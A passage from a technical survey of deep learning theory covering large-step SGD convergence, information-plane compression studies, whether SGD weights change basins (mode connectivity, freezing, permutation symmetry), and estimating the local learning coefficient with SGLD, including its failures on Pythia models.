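Later work still includes the result for linear classifiers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep learning theory, contrasts it with linear regression, where the solutions have finite norm and gradient descent selects the one with the smallest norm.

With large steps, training can have an early unstable phase as well. Emmanouilidis, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-Entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability*, prove results for linear classifiers with K classes and any step size η. If b is the batch size and γ measures how well the classes can be separated, the lowest expected loss during the first t steps is at most

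(K − 1 + ln²(γ²ηt) + η²(1 + 1/b)²) / (γ²ηt)

For two classes, γ = 0.1 and a batch size of one, the bound after a million steps is 0.009 for step size η = 1, 0.005 for η = 10 and 0.04 for η = 100. The moderately large step size, η = 10, gives the best guarantee of the three.

The loss oscillates at first, until it is low enough that each step reduces it on average. Minibatch noise can push the weights back into the unstable region, but with high probability they leave it within a bounded number of steps. Noise does this less often as the loss falls, because the noise and the curvature shrink with the loss. Once the weights are stable, the expected loss falls as 1/t, up to logarithmic factors. The theorems bound the loss but not the margin, so they do not show whether large steps shorten the slow phase that Soudry and colleagues found.

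### What the bins measure

The true mutual information in the 2017 networks probably never changed, so the phases in the information plane come from the binning. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, explain that a deterministic network with a strictly increasing activation function, such as tanh, can encode every input in tiny differences between its outputs. For 4,096 equally likely patterns, I(X;T) is then 12 bits at every epoch, and for continuous inputs it is infinite.

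Goldfeld and Polyanskiy also summarise a study by Goldfeld and colleagues, who added Gaussian noise to the output of every unit. This makes the mutual information finite and dependent on the weights. The information still fell during training, as the layer outputs for inputs with the same label moved closer together. In deterministic networks, the binned estimate measures this clustering too. The 2017 experiment may have detected a real change in how the layer outputs were arranged, but not a loss of information.

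Other early results depended on the network and the estimator. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adapted the bins to each network's range of outputs. Only some ReLU networks showed compression, and an average over 50 of them showed no distinct phases. Networks with several other activation functions without an upper limit also showed compression. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found no compression phase in standard convolutional networks, even with tanh.

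*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) avoids the problem of infinite information by using units that output only 0 or 1. The mutual information between the input and a layer is then the entropy of the layer's output pattern. The paper mainly analyzes layers small enough for a reliable estimate, because with N test inputs the estimate can never exceed log₂N, whatever the true value. A layer of 20 binary units has about a million possible patterns, so even 60,000 inputs are too few. By the paper's criterion, 10,000 inputs are enough for about ten units, and the roughly 800 held-out patterns from the 2017 task are enough for seven.

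They trained 375 networks on the 2017 task and three image datasets, each for 3,000 epochs and with varying weight decay. In most experiments, the information at the end of training was at least 25% below its maximum. In one network trained on handwritten digits, it fell to just above log₂10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so the layer had almost reduced its outputs to one pattern for each of the ten digits.

This confirms that compression can be real, but it does not confirm that compression forms a slow second phase. In the examples Nothnagel and Geiger show in detail, the information was highest in the first epoch, so there was no initial rise. The network for handwritten digits compressed strongly within the first hundred epochs, and another compressed before it had gained much information about the labels. Their measure of compression counts any fall from the maximum, whenever it happens.

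Networks with more compressed layers were also not consistently more accurate. The rank correlation between a layer's information about the input and the network's accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86, depending on the network and the dataset. On the 2017 task it was about 0.5 to 0.6 in all four layers, so networks with less of this information tended to be less accurate. Two of the layers were too wide for reliable estimates, but the two narrower ones gave similar correlations.

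In *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) tested whether clustering and low information go together across networks. They compared about 500 models, spanning eight architectures, trained on five image and text datasets. All the models had noise in the layer under study, which keeps the mutual information finite. To measure clustering, they divided the spread within each class by the squared distance between class centres, so a low score means tight, well-separated clusters.

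In one group of models, whose training objective limited the information, the rank correlation between information and the clustering score was −0.75 on the training data and −0.83 on the test data. Tighter clusters therefore went with *more* information about the input. In a second group, which multiplied the layer's outputs by random noise, the correlation was −0.46, and it changed sign between training settings, from −0.54 in one to 0.37 in another.

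For example, a layer with strong noise carries little information even when its clusters are loose, while a layer with weak noise can distinguish many inputs within a tight cluster. Tighter clusters are therefore not enough to establish that a network has discarded information. This does not contradict Goldfeld and colleagues, who followed individual networks with a fixed noise level through training, whereas Adilova and colleagues compared different networks at the end. Adilova and colleagues suspect that differences in how well the models generalise affect both the clustering and the information, but they have not tested this.

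Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measure how accurately a simple decoder can reconstruct small patches of a layer's input from its output, which avoids estimating mutual information in large networks. Excluding layers that process one pixel position at a time, the share of the variance that the decoder recovered fell from about 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last in seven of nine image networks. Much of this loss depends on how strongly a layer's shape forces it to compress its input. The effect of trained weights, compared with random ones, varied across networks. A layer can therefore discard much of its input because of its architecture, even before training.

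## Whether trained networks change basin

Several experiments test directly whether the weights move between basins during training. In image classifiers, the weights seem to move between valleys early in training and then stop, whereas Zhao proposed a late phase of jumps.

### Barriers between one step and the next

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues measured the loss along the straight line from a network's initial weights to its trained weights and found no significant barriers. Training does not follow that line, however. Xing, Arpit and colleagues (2018), who describe this result in *A Walk with SGD*, examined the path that training takes. For each update, they calculated the loss on the full training set at ten points between the old and new weights. They counted the update as crossing a barrier if the loss at any of these points was higher than at both ends.

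The table gives the number of crossings in one epoch of 450 steps. The first two networks were trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. The third, a small fully connected network, was trained for 40 epochs to classify handwritten digits (MNIST).

| Network | Epoch 1 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 25 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 13 |
| ResNet-56 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 23 |
| Fully connected | 0 | 3 | 5 | – |

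The highest count is only 5% of the steps in its epoch. In VGG-11, the barriers that SGD crossed late in training were also much lower than the training loss at the time.

Most steps instead had a lower loss partway along than at either end. The weights were bouncing between the walls of a valley, above its floor. In the first epoch of VGG-11, their average height above the floor was 0.0625 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.0102 at a rate of 0.05. Under full-batch descent the floor fell steadily along the path, but under SGD it rose and fell.

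A count of zero therefore does not rule out a change of basin. Suppose the floor has a bump of height 0.02 and the weights bounce 0.06 above the floor. The weights can cross the bump without any single step having a barrier in the middle. But noiseless descent with small steps would end in different minima if it started on opposite sides of the bump.

Xing and colleagues also added noise of equal strength in every direction to full-batch gradient descent. The training loss stopped falling at a higher level than without noise. Lowering the learning rate or removing the noise did not help, but switching to SGD did. Evidence about SGD may therefore not apply to the Langevin update.

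### Branching a run without noise

We can find out which basin the weights are in by switching off the noise and seeing where they settle. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* with a fully connected network trained on MNIST. They ran SGD with a learning rate of 0.05 and batches of 50, copied the weights at many checkpoints, and continued training each copy with full-batch gradient descent.

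They compared each pair of end points by dividing the number of test images that both networks misclassified by the number that at least one misclassified. If two networks make 200 and 210 mistakes and share 180 of them, the overlap is 180/230, or 0.78. Unlike a direct comparison of weights, this measure does not depend on the order of the neurons.

Copies from early checkpoints ended up making different mistakes, while copies from later checkpoints made nearly the same ones. Yang and colleagues define the freezing time as the earliest checkpoint from which all later end points have a high overlap with one another. In most settings, the network froze by the time it first classified every training example correctly.

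Up to the freezing time, later copies ended at flatter points with lower test loss. After it, flatness and test loss changed much less. Both results are averages over 20 runs. Flatness was measured as the inverse of the geometric mean of the ten largest eigenvalues of the Hessian.

They then repeated the experiment with learning rates η from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes B from 10 to 500, with 20 runs per setting from the same initial weights. When η/B was larger, meaning stronger noise, the weights froze later in elapsed time, the final weights were more widely spread, and the end points were flatter on average. Test accuracy hardly changed, although the best of the 20 runs did somewhat better under stronger noise.

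A later freezing time doesn't always mean more steps, because elapsed time is η times the number of steps. Freezing at an elapsed time of 5 with η = 0.01 takes 500 steps, while freezing at 10 with η = 0.05 takes only 200.

Overlap in mistakes is only indirect evidence that two networks share a basin, because networks in one connected valley can make different mistakes and networks in separate valleys can make the same ones. The main experiments also used a small network on an easy task, though Yang and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

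Their results are compatible with the low counts of Xing and colleagues, who looked for a barrier within a single step rather than testing where noiseless descent would lead. The weights can change basin by going round a barrier, passing above it, or switching sides before it forms.

### Why the changes stop

Yang and colleagues explain freezing with a model of two valleys that separate as training proceeds. Let y measure the progress of training. At y = 0 the valleys coincide. As y grows, the ridge between them rises and both valleys become flatter. The model assumes that minibatch noise is proportional to the curvature, so flatter valleys also have a lower temperature. In each valley, the ratio of barrier to temperature is

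(r²/(2Δ)) · (y/(y + c))²

where r is the valley's final distance from the ridge, Δ is the strength of the noise, and c sets how quickly the valleys separate.

For r = 0.8 and Δ = 0.02, the ratio is 0.16 at y = c/9, 4 at y = c and 16 at the end, so the exponential factor in the Kramers formula grows from 1.2 to 55 to about 9 million. The weights switch valleys freely early on, but stay in one valley once the expected wait for a switch exceeds the time in which the landscape changes.

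At any fixed stage, stronger noise makes the valleys more equally likely. Suppose the ratio is 3 in the sharper valley and 6 in the flatter one. Leaving out constant factors, the odds in favour of the flatter valley are e³, or about 20 to 1. Doubling the noise halves both ratios and reduces the odds to about 4.5 to 1. In the experiments, however, stronger noise led to flatter end points. In the model, this happens because stronger noise delays freezing until the ratios differ more. If one valley is twice as flat as the other, quadrupling the noise doubles the final odds in favour of the flatter one.

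### Copies trained with different noise

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained a network for k steps, copied it, and trained both copies to the end with the noise still on, using different data orders and augmentations. They measured the error at 30 points on the straight line between the two final sets of weights. They counted the networks as linearly mode connected if the highest error was less than 2 percentage points above the average error at the two ends.

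Copies made at the start of training passed this test only for the smallest network. For the others, the error along the line rose to the level of random guessing, but copies made slightly later passed. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, 2,000 of 63,000 steps (3% of training) were enough. ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, needed 20%. These figures are based on test error. Based on training error, the ResNet-50 copies had to be made somewhat later.

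Copies made later in training also have less time to move apart. To check whether this explained the result, Frankle and colleagues gave every copy a full-length run with the original learning-rate schedule. The result did not change for the two CIFAR-10 networks they tried.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained two copies of a network on identical batches and made one small change to the weights of one copy. In a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a barrier between the trained networks. The same changes had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, a change had to be about 10% of the scale of the initial weights to produce a barrier.

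Ordinary training amplifies tiny differences between the copies, so they can enter different regions early on without a rare climb to higher loss. The Kramers formula does not describe this amplification.

### Straight lines and reordered neurons

Two networks with a barrier on the straight line between them may still be connected by a path without one. One reason is permutation symmetry. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function the network computes.

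A network with one input x and two ReLU units outputs x if the first unit has input and output weights of 1 and the second has input and output weights of −1. Swapping the two units doesn't change the output, but halfway along the straight line between the original and swapped weights, all four weights are zero and so is the output.

A third unit with an output weight of zero lets us swap the two units along a path where the function, and therefore the loss, stays constant. We first copy the first unit's input weight to the spare unit, then gradually transfer the output weight. The first unit's output weight is now zero, so we can move the second unit's weights to it in the same way, and then move the spare unit's weights to the second.

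Ten neurons in a layer can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so two training runs could easily find the same solution with the neurons in different orders. According to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), this led researchers in 2022 to conjecture that most pairs of SGD solutions are linearly connected after a suitable permutation of the neurons. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025), Ito, Yamada and colleagues found that widening the networks makes linear connectivity more likely even without a permutation.

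Kwok and colleagues tried to align the neurons of their diverged copies, but this did not lower the barriers. They conclude that the copies had probably learned different functions, although a better alignment method might still succeed.

Low-loss paths between trained networks are easier to find if they can curve. In 2018, Draxler et al. and Garipov et al. connected networks trained from different initial weights by curved paths of nearly constant loss. Yang et al. found barriers between the end points of separate runs, but only along interpolated paths, so those end points could still belong to one connected valley.

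### Low paths that SGD does not follow

Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, explain why SGD seldom moves along the low-loss paths that join minima. They trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 from different initial weights and found low-loss paths between the trained networks. The loss along these paths was nearly constant and often lower than at the ends, but the curvature rose sharply away from the ends.

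They then placed networks on a path and trained them with SGD, moving the weights back onto the path every 15 steps. The networks drifted towards the nearer end, even where the loss increased in that direction. They drifted faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, which suggests that noise caused the drift.

A loss with two weights shows how this works. Let F(x, y) = ½g(y)x², so that the floor at x = 0 is completely flat and g(y) is the curvature across it. At temperature T, the average of x² is T/g(y), so the average slope along the valley is (T/2)·g′(y)/g(y). The noise therefore has the same effect as an extra loss of (T/2)·log g(y). (Di Carlo and colleagues omit the factor of ½.)

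This extra loss slows a crossing just as a narrow pass does in the Kramers formula. It is proportional to T, so a higher temperature does not make this kind of barrier easier to cross.

Di Carlo and colleagues also repeated the branching experiment of Frankle and colleagues. When they copied the network later in training, the bump in the curvature persisted after the barrier in the loss had disappeared. The curvature may therefore help confine the weights late in training, but the evidence covers only certain paths. When the researchers did not hold the weights on a path, SGD left it in other directions.

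### Slow training without poor minima

Some models have no poor minima to escape from and are still hard to train. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) study tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs through a tree of multiplications. They assume that the network can represent the target exactly, and they use the expected loss over all inputs. They prove that, in this setting, a local minimum is global if its weights have the smallest norm among equivalent settings of the weights. From any point that is not optimal, a lower loss can be reached by a path along which the loss never rises.

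These networks can represent parity functions, which test whether an odd number of the inputs in some subset are 1. Gradient descent cannot learn an unknown parity function in polynomially many steps, according to a standard result that treats each gradient as a statistical estimate of limited precision. Similar results hold for SGD under limits on precision and batch size.

Very flat saddle points may explain the difficulty. For parity on n inputs, Furman and colleagues describe a half-learned solution at a saddle point of order at least n/2. Near a saddle point of order k, the loss falls only as the k-th power of the distance r from it. If the loss is −rᵏ/k, noiseless descent from r = 0.1 to r = 1 takes 2.3 units of time for k = 2 and 12.5 million for k = 10. The delay grows exponentially with k, even though there is no barrier to cross.

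The theorem does not show that training passes close to this saddle point, and noise could shorten the time spent there. It also does not apply to ordinary networks, some of which have poor local minima.

### A stable distribution within one basin

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them. Multiplying all the weights before such a layer by the same positive number therefore does not change the output. For networks where this holds for all the weights, *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (2020) proposed the fast equilibrium conjecture. According to this conjecture, with learning rate η and weight decay λ, the distribution of the network's outputs should settle within about 1/(ηλ) steps, whatever the initial weights.

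This number comes from the balance between gradient steps and weight decay. The loss depends only on the direction of the weight vector w, so the gradient is perpendicular to w. Its norm is G/‖w‖, where G can be treated as constant. Each gradient step adds η²G²/‖w‖² to ‖w‖², and weight decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖². When the two balance, each step turns w by an angle of √(2ηλ). If the turns are random, their squares add up to 1 after 1/(2ηλ) steps, so w has then turned by about one radian.

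Reaching the long-run distribution over all basins can take far more steps, a number exponential in 1/√(ηλ). In *Fast Equilibrium of SGD in Generic Situations*, Li, Wang and Wang (2024) study a continuous-time model of SGD with small ηλ. They prove that the weights stay in their starting basin for an exponentially long time with high probability, and that they reach a stable distribution within it in about 1/(ηλ) steps, up to a logarithmic factor. The proof requires, among other things, that the noise can move the weights in every direction along the valley floor.

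They tested this on 1,280 MNIST images with a network of 1,786 weights. They ran SGD 15 times from each of two initial points, with η = λ = 1/32. Each run lasted 800,000 steps, much longer than 1/(ηλ), which is 1,024 steps. The spread among runs from the same initial point levelled off, but the two groups stayed much further apart than that. A similar test on CIFAR-10 images gave the same result.

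These distances compare weights, but the original conjecture is about outputs. The two groups could be in reordered copies of one valley and produce the same distribution of outputs. The theorem supports fast equilibrium within a basin but does not show that runs in different basins end up with the same outputs. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023) cites evidence that the weights do not mix, and reports that normalisation layers make the outputs mix faster.

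### Larger models

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have other symmetries besides reordering neurons. For example, multiplying an attention head's query weights by an invertible matrix doesn't change the network's output if we adjust the head's key weights to compensate. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) used such symmetries to align independently trained models, choosing transformations that lowered the loss along the line between the models.

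For two Pythia language models with a billion weights each, alignment reduced the barrier from 4.60 to 0.23. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, therefore rose along the line by a factor of 1.26 instead of about 99. The barrier was also low for Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights, but it was much higher for the language model OLMo-7B.

Matching similar weights alone left a barrier of 4.75 in the billion-weight models, slightly higher than with no alignment. Kwok and colleagues used this kind of method on their image networks, so its failure there is weak evidence that the copies had learned different functions. Other results give less support to one shared valley. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) reports testing many permutations of attention heads and finding no linear connectivity between fully reinitialised models on ImageNet or on WikiText-103, a large text dataset.

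*Diffract* (2026) comes closer to a branching experiment. It copied language models at various stages of pretraining and trained the copies on different kinds of text, such as mathematics and code. When the copies came from a checkpoint at 20 billion tokens, averaging their weights produced a model that scored lower on mathematics than the copies did on average. At 4 trillion tokens, the averaged models scored higher than the copies' average, most clearly for the model with 7 billion weights. Copies made later in pretraining thus seem to stay in a shared region, as they do in image networks.

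The trend is less consistent when researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on a new task. Kwok and colleagues found that longer pretraining sometimes made the language models BERT and OLMo more sensitive to small changes in their weights.

*How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) suggests that noise matters more for the choice of basin later in pretraining. In its theory, a basin's attractiveness depends on its loss plus (τ/2)·log det H, where H is the Hessian at the minimum and τ is proportional to η/B. The loss dominates early, but later the two terms are similar in size. This does not contradict early freezing, because the theory describes which basin the noise favours, not how long the weights take to get there.

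No direct test on a large language model appears to exist. None of these studies copies a pretraining run at successive checkpoints, continues the copies without noise, and compares where they end.

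## Sampling on purpose around one trained solution

Some researchers start SGLD at a trained network's weights w* to measure the loss landscape nearby. The chain of iterates has to stay near w*, because a jump to another minimum would spoil the measurement. The researchers usually want to estimate the local learning coefficient λ, which Lau, Furman and colleagues introduced in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) as a measure of a network's complexity.

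### The coefficient and its estimator

Let V(u) be the volume of weights near w* whose loss is less than u above F(w*). For small u, V(u) is proportional to u^λ, sometimes multiplied by a power of log(1/u). In a bowl that curves upwards in all d directions, the width in each direction is proportional to √u, so λ = d/2. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power of the distance adds only 1/4 to λ, and a flat direction adds nothing. A small λ therefore means many nearby weights have almost as low a loss as w*.

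At temperature T, the Gibbs distribution weights each loss level by exp(−u/T). If V(u) is proportional to u^λ, the excess loss u has a density proportional to u^(λ−1)·exp(−u/T), and its average is λT. The estimator is therefore

λ̂ = (average of F(w) − F(w*))/T

The estimate is the average excess loss divided by T. In an ordinary bowl, the average excess loss is dT/2, so the estimate is d/2. With n training examples, Lau and colleagues set T = log(n)/n, which is 0.0000138 for a million examples. If the chain moves to a minimum whose loss is only 0.001 lower, the estimate falls by about 72.

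To keep the chain near w*, they add a pull of strength γ:

w(t+1) = w(t) − (ε/2)·[∇F(w(t))/T + γ(w(t) − w*)] + √ε·ξ(t)

The long-run density is now proportional to exp(−F(w)/T − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

### How strong the pull should be

The pull adds roughly γr²/2 to the exponent in the Kramers formula for a pass at distance r from w*. At r = 1, this makes escape 1.6 times slower for γ = 1, but about 5·10²¹ times slower for γ = 100. The pull also makes distant minima less likely in the long run, even if they are deeper.

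If the pull is too strong, the estimate mostly reflects the pull and not the loss. For a quadratic loss with curvatures h, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give a formula that amounts to

λ̂ = ½ · (sum of h/(h + γT) over all directions)

A direction should contribute 0.5. With a million examples and h = 0.001, it contributes 0.49 at γ = 1, 0.21 at γ = 100 and 0.004 at γ = 10,000.

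If the pull is too weak, the chain can move to a region of lower loss, and the estimate may become negative. In such cases, Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10, smaller steps, and longer chains. They conjecture that the estimator recovers λ under suitable conditions on γ, but leave the conditions and the proof to future work.

The pull also takes about 2/(εγ) steps to have much effect. In one of their experiments, ε = 10⁻⁷ and γ = 1, so this is 20 million steps, but the chains ran for only 50,000. In that time, a weight that does not affect the loss spreads by about 0.07, compared with the 1 that the pull would allow in a long enough run, so these chains stayed local along flat directions mainly because they were short.

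### Flat directions and the loss (xy)²

Trained networks usually have flat directions. For example, if a ReLU unit outputs zero on every training example, changing its output weights does not change the training loss. The curvature constant m is then zero, so the recursion for the squared distance has no damping, and Tzen and colleagues' theorem on staying near a minimum does not apply.

A simple example is F(x, y) = (xy)², the loss of a linear network with two weights in sequence, trained to output zero. The loss is zero on both axes. At a point (x, 0), the curvature is 2x² across the axis and zero along it. At the origin, the curvature is zero in every direction.

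Within the square where |x| and |y| are at most 1, the area with loss below u is 4√u·(1 + ½·log(1/u)). At u = 0.0001, this is 0.22, about 700 times the area for the bowl x² + y². The coefficient λ is 1/2 everywhere on the axes and 1 for the bowl. The extra logarithm appears only at the origin.

For a chain centred on the origin, the average of F under the long-run density can be calculated exactly. With T = 0.0000138, the results are:

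| Pull γ | Long-run estimate (true value 0.5) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 |

Even the weakest pull gives an estimate that is 15% too low, because the logarithm's effect fades very slowly as T falls.

A chain that starts at (1, 0) can drift a long way without crossing a barrier. The valley widens towards the origin, and this pulls the chain inwards, just as changes in curvature pulled SGD along the low-loss paths of Di Carlo and colleagues. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, derives the motion at low temperature. In elapsed time s, and without the pull towards w*, it is

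dx = −(T/x) ds + √(2T) dB(s)

For this process, the probability of reaching the origin within S steps from x₀ is exp(−x₀²/(2εS)). With x₀ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁷, it is about e⁻¹⁰⁰ after 50,000 steps but 61% after 10 million. The elapsed time needed to reach the origin grows only like 1/T, whereas with a barrier it would grow exponentially.

In the limit of zero temperature, Larsson's process stops permanently once it reaches the origin. At realistic temperatures, the origin holds the process only weakly. With T = 0.0000138 and a pull of γ = 1 towards the origin, both weights are within 0.1 of zero only about 30% of the time.

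The drift can also change the quantity the chain is supposed to measure. For F = x²y⁴, λ is 1/2 on the line x = 0, away from the origin, and 1/4 on the line y = 0. A chain that starts at (0, 1) eventually drifts to the origin and continues along the line y = 0. The estimate then falls from 1/2 towards 1/4, even though the chain crossed no barrier and the loss never fell below its starting value. Larsson's analysis suggests that Langevin dynamics generally drifts towards smaller λ along connected minima, but it does not prove that the process converges to the limit it describes.

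### Networks with known answers

Deep linear networks multiply their input by several weight matrices in a row, without activation functions. They have many flat directions, and their learning coefficients can be calculated. Lau and colleagues tested their estimator on such networks with up to 100 million weights, and its estimates closely matched the theoretical values. But the theory gave only the lowest learning coefficient among all global minima, and the points they tested could have had a higher one.

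Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, calculated the exact value at each point they tested. They compared five samplers at "special" points, which are the most degenerate. In smaller networks, they also compared them at more typical "generic" points.

Plain SGLD was accurate at generic points, but its estimates were too low at special ones, possibly because the chain needs time to spread far enough for the loss to rise noticeably. On (xy)², a chain that starts at the origin with step size ε = 10⁻⁷ has a variance of about 0.001 in each weight after 10,000 steps. The average of F/T is then only 0.07, compared with 0.43 in the long run. But larger steps did not solve the problem in the experiments, and mainly caused more runs to fail numerically.

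In the larger networks, the step sizes at which SGLD was accurate on average also made a significant fraction of its runs diverge. A version with RMSProp, which scales each weight's step according to its recent gradients, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes, but it overestimated λ at generic points.

The divergence occurs because each step on (xy)² multiplies x by about 1 − εy²/T. For the values above, this factor exceeds 1 in absolute value once |y| is greater than about 17, and |x| then grows at every step. The theorems of Raginsky, Tzen, Xu and their colleagues exclude such losses by assuming that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks with more than one layer violate this assumption. They regard what keeps the chains local in practice as a central open problem.

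Success on these networks may not carry over to others. In deep linear networks, λ is always half the number of directions that leave the set of minima, but other networks can be more degenerate. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) points out that without known values of λ, it can be hard to tell whether a chain has converged, and tuning its settings can take a lot of work.

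### Signs that a chain has left

The loss along a good chain rises from its starting value and then levels off. If the loss is still rising slowly when the chain ends, the estimate is probably too low. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) rejects settings if the loss has large spikes, does not level off, or levels off at different values in independent chains.

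If the loss stays below its starting value, w* was not the lowest point in the region the chain explored. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes this as the sampler training the model and associates it with a weak pull, a low temperature and a small learning rate.

To detect steps that are too long, Lau and colleagues calculate how often a Metropolis test, which corrects for discretisation errors, would accept the chain's steps. They aim for an acceptance rate of 90% to 95%. They use the test only as a diagnostic, so they do not reject any steps.

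None of these checks would reliably catch the drift on x²y⁴, where the loss levels off at a plausible value on either line. Measuring how far the weights have moved helps, as does varying the settings. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) recommends longer chains to test whether an estimate is stable, but treats the size of the region as part of what is measured. It cautions that such tests do not certify convergence in a neural network.

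Sampling settings that work for one network may fail for another. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), settings carried over from another network gave an estimate of 157 ± 57, and the estimate for a single inactive unit was negative.

### Language models

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* tracked the coefficient through the training of a transformer language model and linked its changes to stages of development. Ji and colleagues list later studies that applied the estimator and related methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a reward model with 9 billion. Such studies usually compare estimates made with the same settings, so an error that affects all the estimates equally matters less.

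Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated the coefficients of attention heads in a small four-layer language model. The RMSProp version of SGLD gave consistent curves over training, while plain SGLD did not. When the steps were too long, the RMSProp version failed visibly, but plain SGLD could return wrong values that looked plausible.

Ji and colleagues measured how far the chains moved in the billion-weight Pythia model on a task of closing nested brackets. They sampled five components and the full model at four training checkpoints, running two chains in each of these 24 cases. They counted a chain as local if it nearly preserved the model's predictions and moved no weight matrix by more than half its typical weight size.

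With γ = 100 and T = 1/636, none of the 48 chains ended in this region. At the smaller of two step sizes, ε = 10⁻⁵, the weights moved by about three times their typical size in 160 steps. The pull removes only about 8% of a displacement in that many steps, so it had almost no effect. For the full model at the end of training, the average loss along the chains fell from 1.38 to 0.81. At least 21 of the 24 estimates were negative, with a median of −172.

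The pull kept the weights within 5% of their typical size only when γ reached about 700,000. At that strength the gradient had a negligible effect, so the chain sampled little more than the Gaussian distribution that the pull defines. No value of γ solved both problems.

The choice of task may partly explain the negative estimates. Pythia was trained to continue general text, so its weights may not be near a minimum of the bracket loss, and the sampler could lower that loss by moving away from them. Chains on the original training loss might behave differently.

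Ji and colleagues instead drew random changes to one component at a time and kept only those inside the permitted region. They measured the loss relative to the model's original predictions, which makes w* an exact minimum. The loss in this region was almost quadratic, so the curvatures alone nearly determined the estimate. As T fell, the estimate kept growing rather than settling at a single value of λ. Over the lowest temperatures they examined, it grew roughly like (1/T)^0.6, so a hundredfold reduction in T raised it about 16-fold.

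The estimates were still informative. Using a sampler with a Metropolis test, Ji and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.64 between a component's estimate and the effect of removing that component. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16.

### What critics dispute

In *My criticism of singular learning theory*, Skalse (2023) argues that we cannot tell from this kind of complexity how a network will generalise. Lau and colleagues accept that λ measures how complex a function is for a particular model, and give an example with one weight w. The model outputs w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. Here λ is 1/2 for f₁ and 1/16 for f₂, so the model is biased towards the lookup table. Lau and colleagues suspect that λ is more informative in realistic networks, but have not proved it.

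A forum post, *When Does the Local Learning Coefficient Track Circuit Formation?*, tests whether changes in the estimate reveal when a network forms new internal structure. Its author trained a small network with 20 random seeds, and only about a quarter of the runs showed the expected sudden change in structure. When the change was clean, the estimate was higher at that point than at random points in the same run. But the estimate drifted about three times as much in a setting where no sudden change occurs. This is evidence against using the estimate alone, though it comes from a toy model.

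Another objection, from *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, is that the theory is exact in the limit of infinite data but can have very large errors for networks with many weights and limited data. The theory also treats a direction as flat only if it is exactly flat. For example, the loss y² + 10⁻⁸x² has a λ of 1 because it curves upwards in both directions. But with a million examples and γ = 1, the long-run estimate is 0.50, because the curvature along x is too small to have a noticeable effect. It takes about a billion examples for that direction to contribute even half of its share.
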